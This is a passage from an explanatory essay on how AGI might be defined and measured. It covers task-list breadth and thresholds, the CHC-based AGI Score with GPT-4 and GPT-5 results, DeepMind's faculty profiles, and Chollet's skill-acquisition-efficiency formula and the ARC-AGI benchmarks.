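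Morris and colleagues had the opposite worry about Marcus's earlier list of five tasks, four of which were close to ones in the bet. They thought that failing some of the five might show that a system was not AGI, but they weren't sure that passing all five would show that it was.

### Which tasks, and how many?

"Most tasks" has no definite meaning until somebody lists the tasks. Suppose a system is Competent at 60 tasks on a list of 100. Without any change to the system, its developer could raise the figure to 75% (60 of 80) by removing 20 tasks that it fails. A critic could lower it to 46% (60 of 130), which is no longer "most", by adding 30 tasks that it fails to the original list.

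*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that performance is only as general as the set of tasks tested, and that whoever claims generality chooses the set and can enlarge or narrow it afterwards. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level intelligence" can't serve as a theoretical definition, partly because there is no canonical distribution of tasks and no agreed way to add abilities together.

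Breadth can be meaningful even though no list of tasks is uniquely correct. Inflation also depends on which goods statisticians put in the basket, and the figure is useful because they publish the basket and don't change it to suit the government. A claim about breadth can be just as definite if it comes with its list, and it is more convincing if someone other than the developer chose the list before seeing the results. Without a list, nobody can justify saying that a system is competent at most tasks.

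Morris and colleagues say they have not settled which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. This standard is much stricter than the ordinary meaning of "most".

### The problem of thresholds

A scheme of this kind has one cut-off for proficiency at each task and another for the share of tasks that must meet it, and a tiny difference at either can decide the result. Suppose system E reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 51 of 100 tasks and fails completely at the other 49, while system F reaches the 49th percentile on all 100. If "most" means more than half, E is Competent and F is not, although F seems much more general. Raising the share to 90 tasks would exclude E, but F still wouldn't qualify, and a system that reached the 50th percentile on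 90 tasks would outrank one that reached it on 89.

Chance makes this worse. Suppose the pass mark is 90 out of 100, and testers draw the 100 tasks at random from a much larger pool. A system that can do 88% of the pool would pass about one time in three, and one that can do 92% would fail about one time in six, so a single test could rank the two in the wrong order.

The obvious improvement is to report the measurements as well as the level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper that Morris co-wrote, recommends a profile. Testers give the same tasks to AI systems and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten mental faculties, they then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, with an estimate of the uncertainty. Such a profile would show how small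 the gap is between the 49th and 50th percentiles.

The paper also notes that the Superhuman level is difficult to establish, because the margin of error on a sample's best score is hard to estimate and even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability. A system could outscore everyone in a sample of 1,000 people and still score below someone outside it.

Even with profiles, a contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a yes-or-no cut-off. But it can at least require a margin, so that a system qualifies only when its score is clearly above the cut-off.

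### Lists that keep growing

Once a list is public and fixed, developers can train systems for it. High scores may then show only that they used data or built-in knowledge to produce the listed skills, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) says that much AI testing assumes a fixed set of tasks can reliably stand for intelligence, and that this assumption needs scrutiny.

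Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret, which helps but may not be enough. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest built around abstract puzzles, describes a new form of overfitting in which models benefit from knowing the format of the test. According to the report, this probably helped models solve the puzzles, but the size of the effect is unknown.

As a remedy, Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark", with a procedure for generating and agreeing on new tasks. Testers can show that a system is not an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If the system keeps passing the great majority of tasks, including the new ones, any undiscovered failures are probably too specialised to matter in practice. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) also recommends living benchmarks as a defence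 against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people treat it as a target.

This would make the count harder to manipulate. A task that nobody had thought of when developers built a system is also more likely to be new to it, so success on the added tasks is some evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar problems, as well as evidence of its breadth.

How testers choose the added tasks also affects the score. Suppose a system passes 90 of 100 tasks, and testers add 20 more because current systems fail them. Its score falls to 90 of 120, or 75%, though it can do everything it could before. Searching for failures helps testers find gaps, but it biases their estimate of breadth. Keeping two lists would be safer, one of tasks sampled from what people do and one of known failures.

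Parts of a living benchmark exist. The organisers of the ARC contest revise their puzzles as AI improves, but the puzzles cover only a small part of what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best evaluations available at the time. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues still judged existing benchmarks insufficient because they left large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition. The same month Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for outsiders who wrote tests for five of the least covered abilities, with results due on 1 June. A contest can supply many new tasks at once, but a living benchmark also needs someone to keep adding tasks and an agreed rule for which to accept. None of these efforts yet provides both across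 the full range of cognitive tasks.

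## Scoring ten cognitive abilities against an educated adult

A list of tasks has to keep growing because people can do an endless variety of them. Psychologists can't watch someone try every job, so they give a few dozen short tests and use the scores to infer abilities, such as memory and reasoning, that the person would use in most jobs. Some AI researchers want to test machines the same way.

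A list of abilities can be fairly short, and it helps to explain failures. If a system can't manage a project, separate tests of its abilities make it easier to tell whether it plans badly or forgets what the client asked for. Separate tests also make it harder for a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a system that remembers nothing from one day to the next can still answer questions about a long report if someone gives it the whole report each time.

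### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The best-known list of human abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining the correlations among many test scores in terms of a few hidden dimensions.

Suppose 1,000 people take two verbal tests (vocabulary and general knowledge) and two spatial tests (mental rotation and paper folding). The tests in each pair correlate at 0.7, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3. A verbal factor and a spatial factor would explain this pattern. Because the verbal and spatial tests also correlate with each other, an analyst could add a general factor above both.

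CHC theory draws on more than a century of such studies and arranges abilities in a hierarchy. Narrow abilities, such as associative memory (e.g. linking a face to a name), belong to broad ones, such as long-term storage. According to *A Definition of AGI*, almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals came to follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly, in the late 1990s and 2000s. The paper calls the theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition but also cites psychologists who challenge it. Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the paper, helped develop the theory.

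### The AGI Score

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors defined an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency at them. *A Definition of AGI* uses CHC theory to make this measurable. It scores ten abilities worth 10% each and adds them up to give an AGI Score. Only a system that scores 100% is an AGI. Physical skills don't count, because the aim is to measure a mind rather than its sensors and motors.

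The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | everything from recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
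| On-the-spot reasoning | solving new problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
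| Auditory processing | understanding and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't describe the best systems of 2026. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and two came from working memory for images and for images paired with words or sounds. Another 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

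The ten points for each ability are divided among narrower ones, and the rules for earning them vary:

- **Science (2 points).** A system earns both points if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. The top mark in an American Advanced Placement exam, which often puts a candidate in about the top fifth, is enough to show proficiency in chemistry or biology.
- **Induction (4 points).** The system solves Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one has to work out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Half the points are for puzzles described in words and half for puzzles shown as pictures. For each half, a system earns nothing if it scores below the human median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points from there.
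- **Visual reasoning (2 points).** A system must be proficient at every kind of problem in this group and score above 80% on each of five published tests, one of which is about reading clock faces. A system with perfect scores on four tests and 79% on the clocks would earn nothing.
- **Long-term memory storage (10 points).** The tester presents something new, such as a phone number, a film or a 3,000-word story, and asks about it in a separate session. In many of the tests the system has 48 hours' worth of other experiences in between. It can't use external tools such as internet search.

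*A Definition of AGI* usually requires a high score on a published test for the points but does not treat it as sufficient, because developers may have trained the system on similar questions. Graders should rephrase questions or use new ones. Anyone can do the grading, so two careful people may reach different totals for the same system.

Full marks require more than "well-educated adult" suggests, including competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus as well as the 90th percentile in induction. A well-educated historian who has forgotten her calculus would fall short of 100%. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that a perfect score represents someone highly proficient in everything they test, rather than someone with a college degree. A machine with a perfect score would easily satisfy their informal definition, but a machine could probably match most educated adults overall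 and still score well below 100%.

### What the weights imply

On-the-spot reasoning is the most direct test of solving new problems, but it is worth only ten points out of 100, so a system with none of this ability could still score 90%. Adapting to a change of rules is worth one of those ten points. The test is a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning and the player learns only whether each choice was right. Recognising letters and counting them in words is also worth one point.

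One reply is that 90% isn't AGI. A system that can't reason about new problems, or can't form new memories, fails the definition however well it does elsewhere. The other reply is that Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be a good reason to give it extra weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this correlation may not hold for AI systems.

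Both replies are reasonable, but the first defends only the pass mark. People also use the score to describe progress, and nothing in the scoring shows that 57% is a little over half the distance to AGI. Neither model earned any of the ten points for storing new memories, and the last points may take far more or far less work than the first.

Equal weights are also a choice, as the paper concedes, and different weights would change the totals. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. If vision, hearing and speed didn't count, it would score 63%. But no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in every ability. And any weight on long-term memory storage would keep both models below 100%.

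Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the total can mislead. For example, a system could score 90% with no memory storage, and would in effect have amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but the total is a sum, so high scores for some abilities can make up for low scores for others. Other ways of averaging the ten scores would lower the result more when one of them is zero. The paper recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

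### Jagged profiles

GPT-5's ten scores are uneven. The model earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. *A Definition of AGI* links the high scores to abilities that benefit from vast amounts of training data. Existing training data cannot supply new memories, such as what a user said yesterday.

Because of this unevenness, a total score is less informative for machines than for people. Human abilities correlate, so someone who does very well overall is unlikely to be very bad at any one of them. An employer can assume that an applicant who is excellent at mathematics will remember her colleagues' names the next day, but couldn't have safely assumed the same of GPT-5.

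A system can also be uneven within a single ability, getting a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that tests whether leading models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that most existing tests measure the upper limits of what models can do in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. Reliability matters because small error rates add up over repeated attempts or the steps of a long task. DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the leading models still fail, which shows that it expected such tasks to exist but not how common they are.

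### Workarounds for missing abilities

A system can sometimes use a strong ability to compensate for a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and discuss two in detail.

The first uses working memory in place of long-term memory. A language model has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. If the window is large enough, a user can put a whole codebase or a month of correspondence into it, and the model will seem to remember all of it. But the user has to supply the material again for each new session. Processing it takes a lot of computation, and too much material can make it harder for the model to pick out what matters. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the method fails when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's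 parameters as it learns.

The second workaround uses a search tool in place of reliable recall. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. To pass, a model has to hallucinate on fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions without searching. Many products reduce the problem by looking up documents before the model answers. According to the paper, this hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting memory for private conversations and changing circumstances.

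Some workarounds are arguably not failures. People write things down too, and nobody considers a lawyer less intelligent because she keeps files. A chatbot that writes notes about each conversation and automatically reads them before the next one might remember a user's preferences and the plot of a story well enough to pass several of the storage tests. The ban on external tools clearly excludes internet search, but it is less clear whether it excludes notes that are part of the system. If the notes are allowed, a product could earn some of the ten points without any change to the underlying model. Notes would still be a poor substitute for practice in learning skills such as riding a bicycle.

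### DeepMind's profile without a total

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published another list of ten abilities, which they call faculties. They argued that earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, did not cover the full range of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Their list draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science rather than on CHC theory alone.

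Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The list includes attention and metacognition, which are not headings in the AGI Score, but has no separate category for mathematics or reading. Speed is not counted as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues still recommend measuring it, since a self-driving car must recognise a hazard in time to respond.

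Testing produces the profile mentioned in the previous section, which gives the percentage of sampled adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't add the ten percentages into a total. They want independently audited tasks that vary in format and difficulty, with the same instructions and tools for people and machines.

The comparison with people is the main improvement on the AGI Score, which takes its standards from many separate sources, such as exam marks and published human accuracy on particular tests. If the same people take every test, testers can also see how uneven human profiles are. The paper proposes the method but profiles only three hypothetical systems, so it has no results comparing real models with people.

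Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching the abilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten, as with the ten skills in the earlier example. Such a system would be unusually well rounded by human standards, even if it was not outstanding in any of them.

Burnell and colleagues also treat tools differently. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. The chatbot's notes would therefore count as part of its memory. They admit that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. A model's apparent intelligence also then depends on its harness, the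 software around it. Neither approach seems right for every purpose. Someone choosing a product needs to know what the whole system can do, but a researcher who wants to know what the model itself has learned has to take the tools away.

### The contest for new tests

DeepMind's contest for new tests covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, entrants had to solve the problem that general tests mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or matching it to something in its training data.

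Two researchers at Eros GenAI won one of the four grand prizes with GAUGE, a test of metacognition. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from their company, GAUGE measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether it behaves differently when its confidence is low, and whether the two are connected. For example, a model may report only 40% confidence in an answer but give it anyway when it could have declined. The researchers tested eight models with questions about mathematics, logic and facts. GAUGE looks like a useful addition because a test that counts only correct answers can't distinguish a model that recognizes when it is likely to be wrong from one that guesses.

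*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion article on nocode.tech, repeats complaints from the forum Hacker News that an AI had written another winning entry, which took a grand prize. The article offers no evidence of its own, and a test written by an AI could still be good. But a prize doesn't establish that a test measures the faculty in its title. Establishing that takes the independent audit and the human sample that Burnell and colleagues require, and a full profile needs both for all ten faculties.

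### Do human abilities suit machines?

A more basic objection is that categories from human testing may not fit machines. Factor analysis groups two tests together because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Machines acquire abilities differently, so theirs may group differently. Even within "reading and writing", GPT-4 earned all three points for writing but none for recognising letters and decoding words, which children learn years before they write essays. It scored zero there because it processes text in chunks and had trouble identifying the letters within them.

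Burnell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving with lidar. They regard their list as a starting point. The categories can be useful even if they don't match how a machine works, because they describe what people can do, which a machine has to match under both definitions. The items on a checklist don't have to correlate. The objection is stronger against inferences that go beyond the checklist. A psychologist can learn a lot about how a person will cope at work from a good score on a short memory test, but a developer may learn little about a machine from the same score. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

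The AGI Score also penalizes missing senses. A system that handled only text would lose the 20 points for vision and hearing and eight of the ten for working memory, so it could not score above 72% however well it reasoned. All the tests of visual processing and visual working memory use pictures or video, so the generally intelligent person in the earlier example, blind from birth, could score at most 86%. The senses belong in a description of what a system can do, because a typical adult uses sight and hearing at work and a machine without them can do less. But this doesn't justify making each sense a condition of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues are more flexible, saying that a system may not need every form of input to behave intelligently. They leave touch and smell out of their detailed list for now because the importance of those senses is unclear.

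Finally, neither list includes self-direction, the capacity to start work and continue it unprompted. A chatbot may wait for a prompt only because its developers set it up that way, though some people think such a system can't be at human level, since an adult who never did anything without instructions would seem seriously impaired. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and initiative belongs at least partly to the second category. *A Definition of AGI* has a separate term, "self-sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and it allows that such a system might arrive before or after AGI.

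This addresses the complaint about initiative better than the one about persistence. Keeping a project on course for a month is an ability, but planning is worth only one point in the AGI Score. A system could pass many short tests and still drift off course in the third week of a project. DeepMind's list covers this more fully under executive functions, but Burnell and colleagues also insist that anyone who deploys a system should test it on the complete job.

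## General intelligence as solving unfamiliar problems

On-the-spot reasoning counts for ten of the AGI Score's 100 points. Other researchers think general intelligence is almost entirely the ability to solve new problems. In their view, intelligence produces skills, and it is also what a person or machine relies on when it has no suitable skill.

Knowing how to do many things is different from being able to figure things out. One cook might have memorised 500 recipes, while another knows only 50 but can make a decent meal from whatever is in a stranger's cupboard. The second cook has less know-how but can cope in more kitchens.

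In *“Artificial General Intelligence”: an extremely brief FAQ*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024) describes AGI mainly by abilities that nobody could build in beforehand as finished skills. His examples include inventing new science from scratch, founding a company with seed capital, and expertly piloting a remote-controlled robot after very little practice. In a later version of the FAQ, he adds that ChatGPT is definitely not an AGI in this sense.

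Human history is the main evidence that such an ability exists. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface of the sea. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale without any instinct for flying or deep diving. The forum article *general intelligence* makes a similar point about special relativity and skyscrapers. According to that article, an AGI should be able to learn subjects "it had no inkling of when it was switched on".

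Goertzel emphasizes transferring knowledge from one domain to another, which is usually the quickest way to solve an unfamiliar problem. Someone who has run a restaurant will learn to run a hotel faster than someone who has never run anything, even though few of the tasks are the same.

### Why skill can be bought

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, turned this view into a formal definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and anyone who plays it well must have learned it using an ability they could have used to learn many other things. But a program can become just as skilled with little or no intelligence of its own.

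A system can have a skill because its designers built it in. Suppose an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution as a program. The program gets the puzzle right, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

The other way is to use a huge amount of data. For example, a program could store every situation it has seen in a video game, along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would look up the most similar stored one and copy the move. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those in its data.

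Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet concludes that a machine's skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. A skilled machine may still be intelligent, but judging whether it is requires knowing how it got its skill.

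### Local, broad and extreme generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. Chollet distinguishes several degrees of it.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | only cases it can work out completely in advance | a noughts-and-crosses program that checks every position |
| Local | new cases of a known task | a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen |
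| Broad | unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks | a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | people |

Like the earlier definition of a novel problem, his stricter standard requires situations to be new to both the system and its developers.

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that people deal with. Like Pennachin and Goertzel, he doesn't think people are general in any absolute sense. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, since a very fit person can run, swim and climb but would die on the surface of Venus. He therefore measures intelligence across human tasks, whereas Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single absolute scale for all intelligent systems.

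### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. To make this exact, he uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. He defines the solution to a task as the shortest program that performs the task well enough. He then expresses what a system knew at the start, and what it learned later, as fractions of the solution's length.

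In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is:

*I* = average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ *p*(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | how much value the tester places on success at the task |
| θ | the level of skill that counts as success |
| C | a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to that level |
| *p*(C) | the probability of that curriculum |
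| GD | generalisation difficulty: the fraction of the solution still missing from the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have been perfect in training |
| P | priors: the fraction of the solution that the system contains before training |
| E | experience: the relevant information that training offers and the system still lacks, added up over every step |

The sum (Σ) adds the results for every curriculum that leads to success. Failed curricula add nothing, so a system that reaches the required level only half the time gets a lower score.

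An invented card game shows how the formula distinguishes two systems that end up equally skilled. Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long. Both systems can already count and compare cards, which gives them 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. Each practice session contains the other 800 bits for a system able to learn them. A program that played only the practice hands perfectly would still lack half of the solution, so GD is 0.5. For simplicity, ω and θ are both 1, and both systems always succeed in the end.

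The fast learner absorbs everything in one session, so E is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs 160 bits per session and needs five sessions. Chollet counts the information in each session that the learner still lacked, which is 800 bits in the first session, then 640, 480, 320 and 160. These add up to 2,400 bits, so E is 2.4.

- Fast learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5
- Slow learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 2.4) ≈ 0.19

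The two would do equally well in a tournament, but the fast learner is about 2.6 times as intelligent by this measure, at least for this one game.

Now suppose that the designers of a third system build in 900 of the 1,000 bits. It plays well, like the other two. Like the fast learner, it needs only one session, and its P + E is 1 (0.9 + 0.1). But only 100 bits were missing at the start, so neither GD nor the system's score can be more than 0.1.

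The figures in this example are invented. In practice, a tester could at best approximate the formula, because no general method exists for finding the length of the shortest program that performs a given task. The formula also leaves out computing time, so a program that needed only three examples of a puzzle but then searched through billions of possible rules could score very well. Chollet recognises that one could also count computation, time, energy or risk. Risk would matter for a system that crashed in every driving lesson, even if it needed only a few lessons to learn.

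Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written partly as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. This view seems fair, since few people would call a wise old judge unintelligent for learning new things slowly.

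### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet published the definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. It consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and the matching output grid. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, getting every square right within three attempts.

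Several features of the design follow from the definition. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. To limit the influence of prior knowledge, the puzzles contain no words, learned symbols or pictures of real things. They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which infants seem to have at birth or develop very early: an understanding that objects hold together and that some things act towards goals, the ability to count small numbers, and basic geometry. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't solve them in advance and build the answers into their programs.

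ARC-AGI-2 kept this format. Its puzzles require more complex combinations of rules, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the three versions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, now runs the tests. Its president, Greg Kamradt, explained in *Measuring AGI* (2025) that the foundation tested more than 400 people in San Diego to make sure that people could solve every puzzle it included.

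Kamradt argued that a grid puzzle gives the test-taker all the necessary information at once, whereas much of human intelligence involves finding out what is going on. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and a few available actions, and has to try the actions to find out what they do and what the goal is. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways, which tests whether the player can use what it learned. *Schema* (2026), which tests AI agents on the games, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions.

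*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a system on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the system takes 100, its score for that level is (10/100)², or 1%. A system that took 20 actions would get 25%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

*ARC Prize 2025* equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are close but not identical, because a player uses some actions to explore the game and others to carry out a plan. A system that learns the rules immediately but then plays inefficiently could get the same score as one that learns slowly but plays efficiently.

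### Unknown training histories

Outsiders rarely know what a system has encountered, so they can't easily tell which problems are new to it. Chatbots have finished Pokémon games, for example, but Kamradt notes that their training data contained a great deal about Pokémon.

Hidden tests are the main answer to this. Kamradt planned to run systems on the private games without internet access, so that neither the systems nor their developers could have seen the games. Academic researchers, however, have to use the public games, which can't be hidden. Both *Schema* and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) report tests on all 25 of them. Over time, it becomes harder to rule out that a new model has seen those games in training. Secrecy also hides only the individual puzzles, so it doesn't prevent the overfitting to a test's format that *ARC Prize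 2025* described.

Chollet suggested another approach that doesn't require complete novelty. Researchers would train a system on one game and then measure how much practice it needs to master unpublished variants with different rules. Good human players of Dota 2, for example, can often play a brand new character well on the first attempt. Researchers could judge how far the variants are from what the system has already learned, but only if they control its training, which they don't for commercial models.

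The same lack of access makes the formula hard to apply, because it requires values for P and E. Chollet admitted in 2019 that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and he recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. Kamradt would like to divide a system's results by the energy it used or by the amount of its training data, but these figures are hard to get from companies with closed models. The foundation therefore uses cost and action counts as stand-ins.

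These stand-ins leave out most of a system's history. In the card game example, counting actions would be something like counting practice sessions. The fast learner and the third system each needed one session, so they would look equally good, even though the third system started with 90% of the solution. Human players also have unmeasured experience, since many adults have played video games for years. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore best understood as a measure of how efficiently a system learns *given everything it started with*. Users often care about this, but it isn't intelligence as Chollet defined it.

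### Are grid puzzles a narrow skill?

Solving ARC's coloured grids could be one more skill, like playing chess. Researchers in the 1970s thought that a program would need general reasoning to play chess well, but they were wrong. Chollet raised the possibility that some unforeseen shortcut would let a program solve ARC without general reasoning too. He also considered it a weakness that nobody had established whether success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

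He was optimistic because people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks. But, as with the AGI Score, the correlation may not hold for machines, and developers could have trained systems specifically to solve grid puzzles too.

Researchers can also check how much a test depends on its format. *DiG-bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can discover the rules of text-based games, converts five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games into text to see how much of their difficulty comes from vision and spatial reasoning. The versions are not exactly equivalent, because some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature. Even so, a system that can figure out the rules in both forms has shown more general ability than one that can do so only with grids.

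Kamradt argues that we don't have AGI as long as testers can still find problems that people can solve and machines can't. By this standard, failing the ARC-AGI tests is evidence that a system isn't AGI, but passing them doesn't prove that it is, despite their name. Chollet likewise designed the first ARC to measure broad generalisation, not extreme generalisation, so by his classification even a perfect score would not show that a system was general in the human sense.

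### Quick learners who know little

By Chollet's definition, a machine that learns faster than any person is highly intelligent even if it was first switched on this morning. But it should not perform surgery, because it has not yet learned how. A hospital would much rather have a machine that learns slowly but already performs surgery well.

The usual reply is that a fast learner will soon have whatever skills one wants. Chollet argues that a system able to learn efficiently in some field should have no trouble developing the skills of that field. This is right if the machine has time, good teaching and room for mistakes, but some work, such as surgery, leaves little room for mistakes. Chollet also accepts that skill is the right measure when someone only wants a particular task done. The objection therefore shows that learning ability and usefulness are different, and that a buyer should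 ask about both, but not that learning ability is the wrong meaning for "intelligence". People also call children intelligent before they have useful skills.

### Frozen skills

Developers usually train a large language model for months and then fix its parameters. From then on, the model doesn't permanently learn anything from the people who use it. Some critics conclude that such a model can't be a general intelligence, however many skills it has, because those skills no longer change.

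The argument depends on what having a skill means. When people say that someone can play a competitive game, they assume that she will adapt if an opponent tries something strange, even if she loses the first few rounds. Most jobs also change, and a tax adviser who knew only last year's rules would soon give bad advice. OpenAI Five's skill was fixed, while its human opponents kept learning.

Continued learning after release would address only part of the complaint, because the model might still learn too slowly. The forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* contrasts people, who often learn a concept from a few examples or none, with deep learning models, which may need 1,000 photographs to recognise a banana. For some skills, large collections of examples are rare. For instance, few recordings of psychotherapy are available because the sessions are private.

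The most important reply is that fixed parameters don't prevent a model from learning within its context window. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, a good model can then play it. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can learn games without being told the rules. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, agents running on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had to infer each game's rules and goals from the results of their actions. If such an agent finishes a game that was not in its training data, it has learned something new without any change to its parameters.

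Chollet's definition distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces, which are fixed solutions to particular tasks. In his 2019 example of a neural network, the training process was the intelligent system and the finished network was only a skill program. A language model that reads three examples of a puzzle and writes a program to solve it doesn't fit this division, because the finished network is producing skill programs of its own. It therefore seems wrong to say that a model has no general intelligence simply because its parameters are fixed.

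But a model normally loses what it learns this way when the context ends, so it has the amnesia that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. People with severe amnesia can work out a new puzzle, which surely takes intelligence, but they can't spend five years becoming an architect. So a model's frozen parameters are a weak objection to the claim that it can solve unfamiliar problems, but a much stronger objection to the claim that it can learn any job a person can.

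### A third dimension

If a system's skill can differ this much from its ability to learn, it may be better to report both than to decide which one to call general intelligence. A participant in a forum discussion made a similar suggestion about language models. He considered them general in that developers can train them to do an immense range of tasks, but not in that they can learn widely once in use. He thought it more useful to ask how good they are at figuring out new things while running than to argue about whether they are "general".

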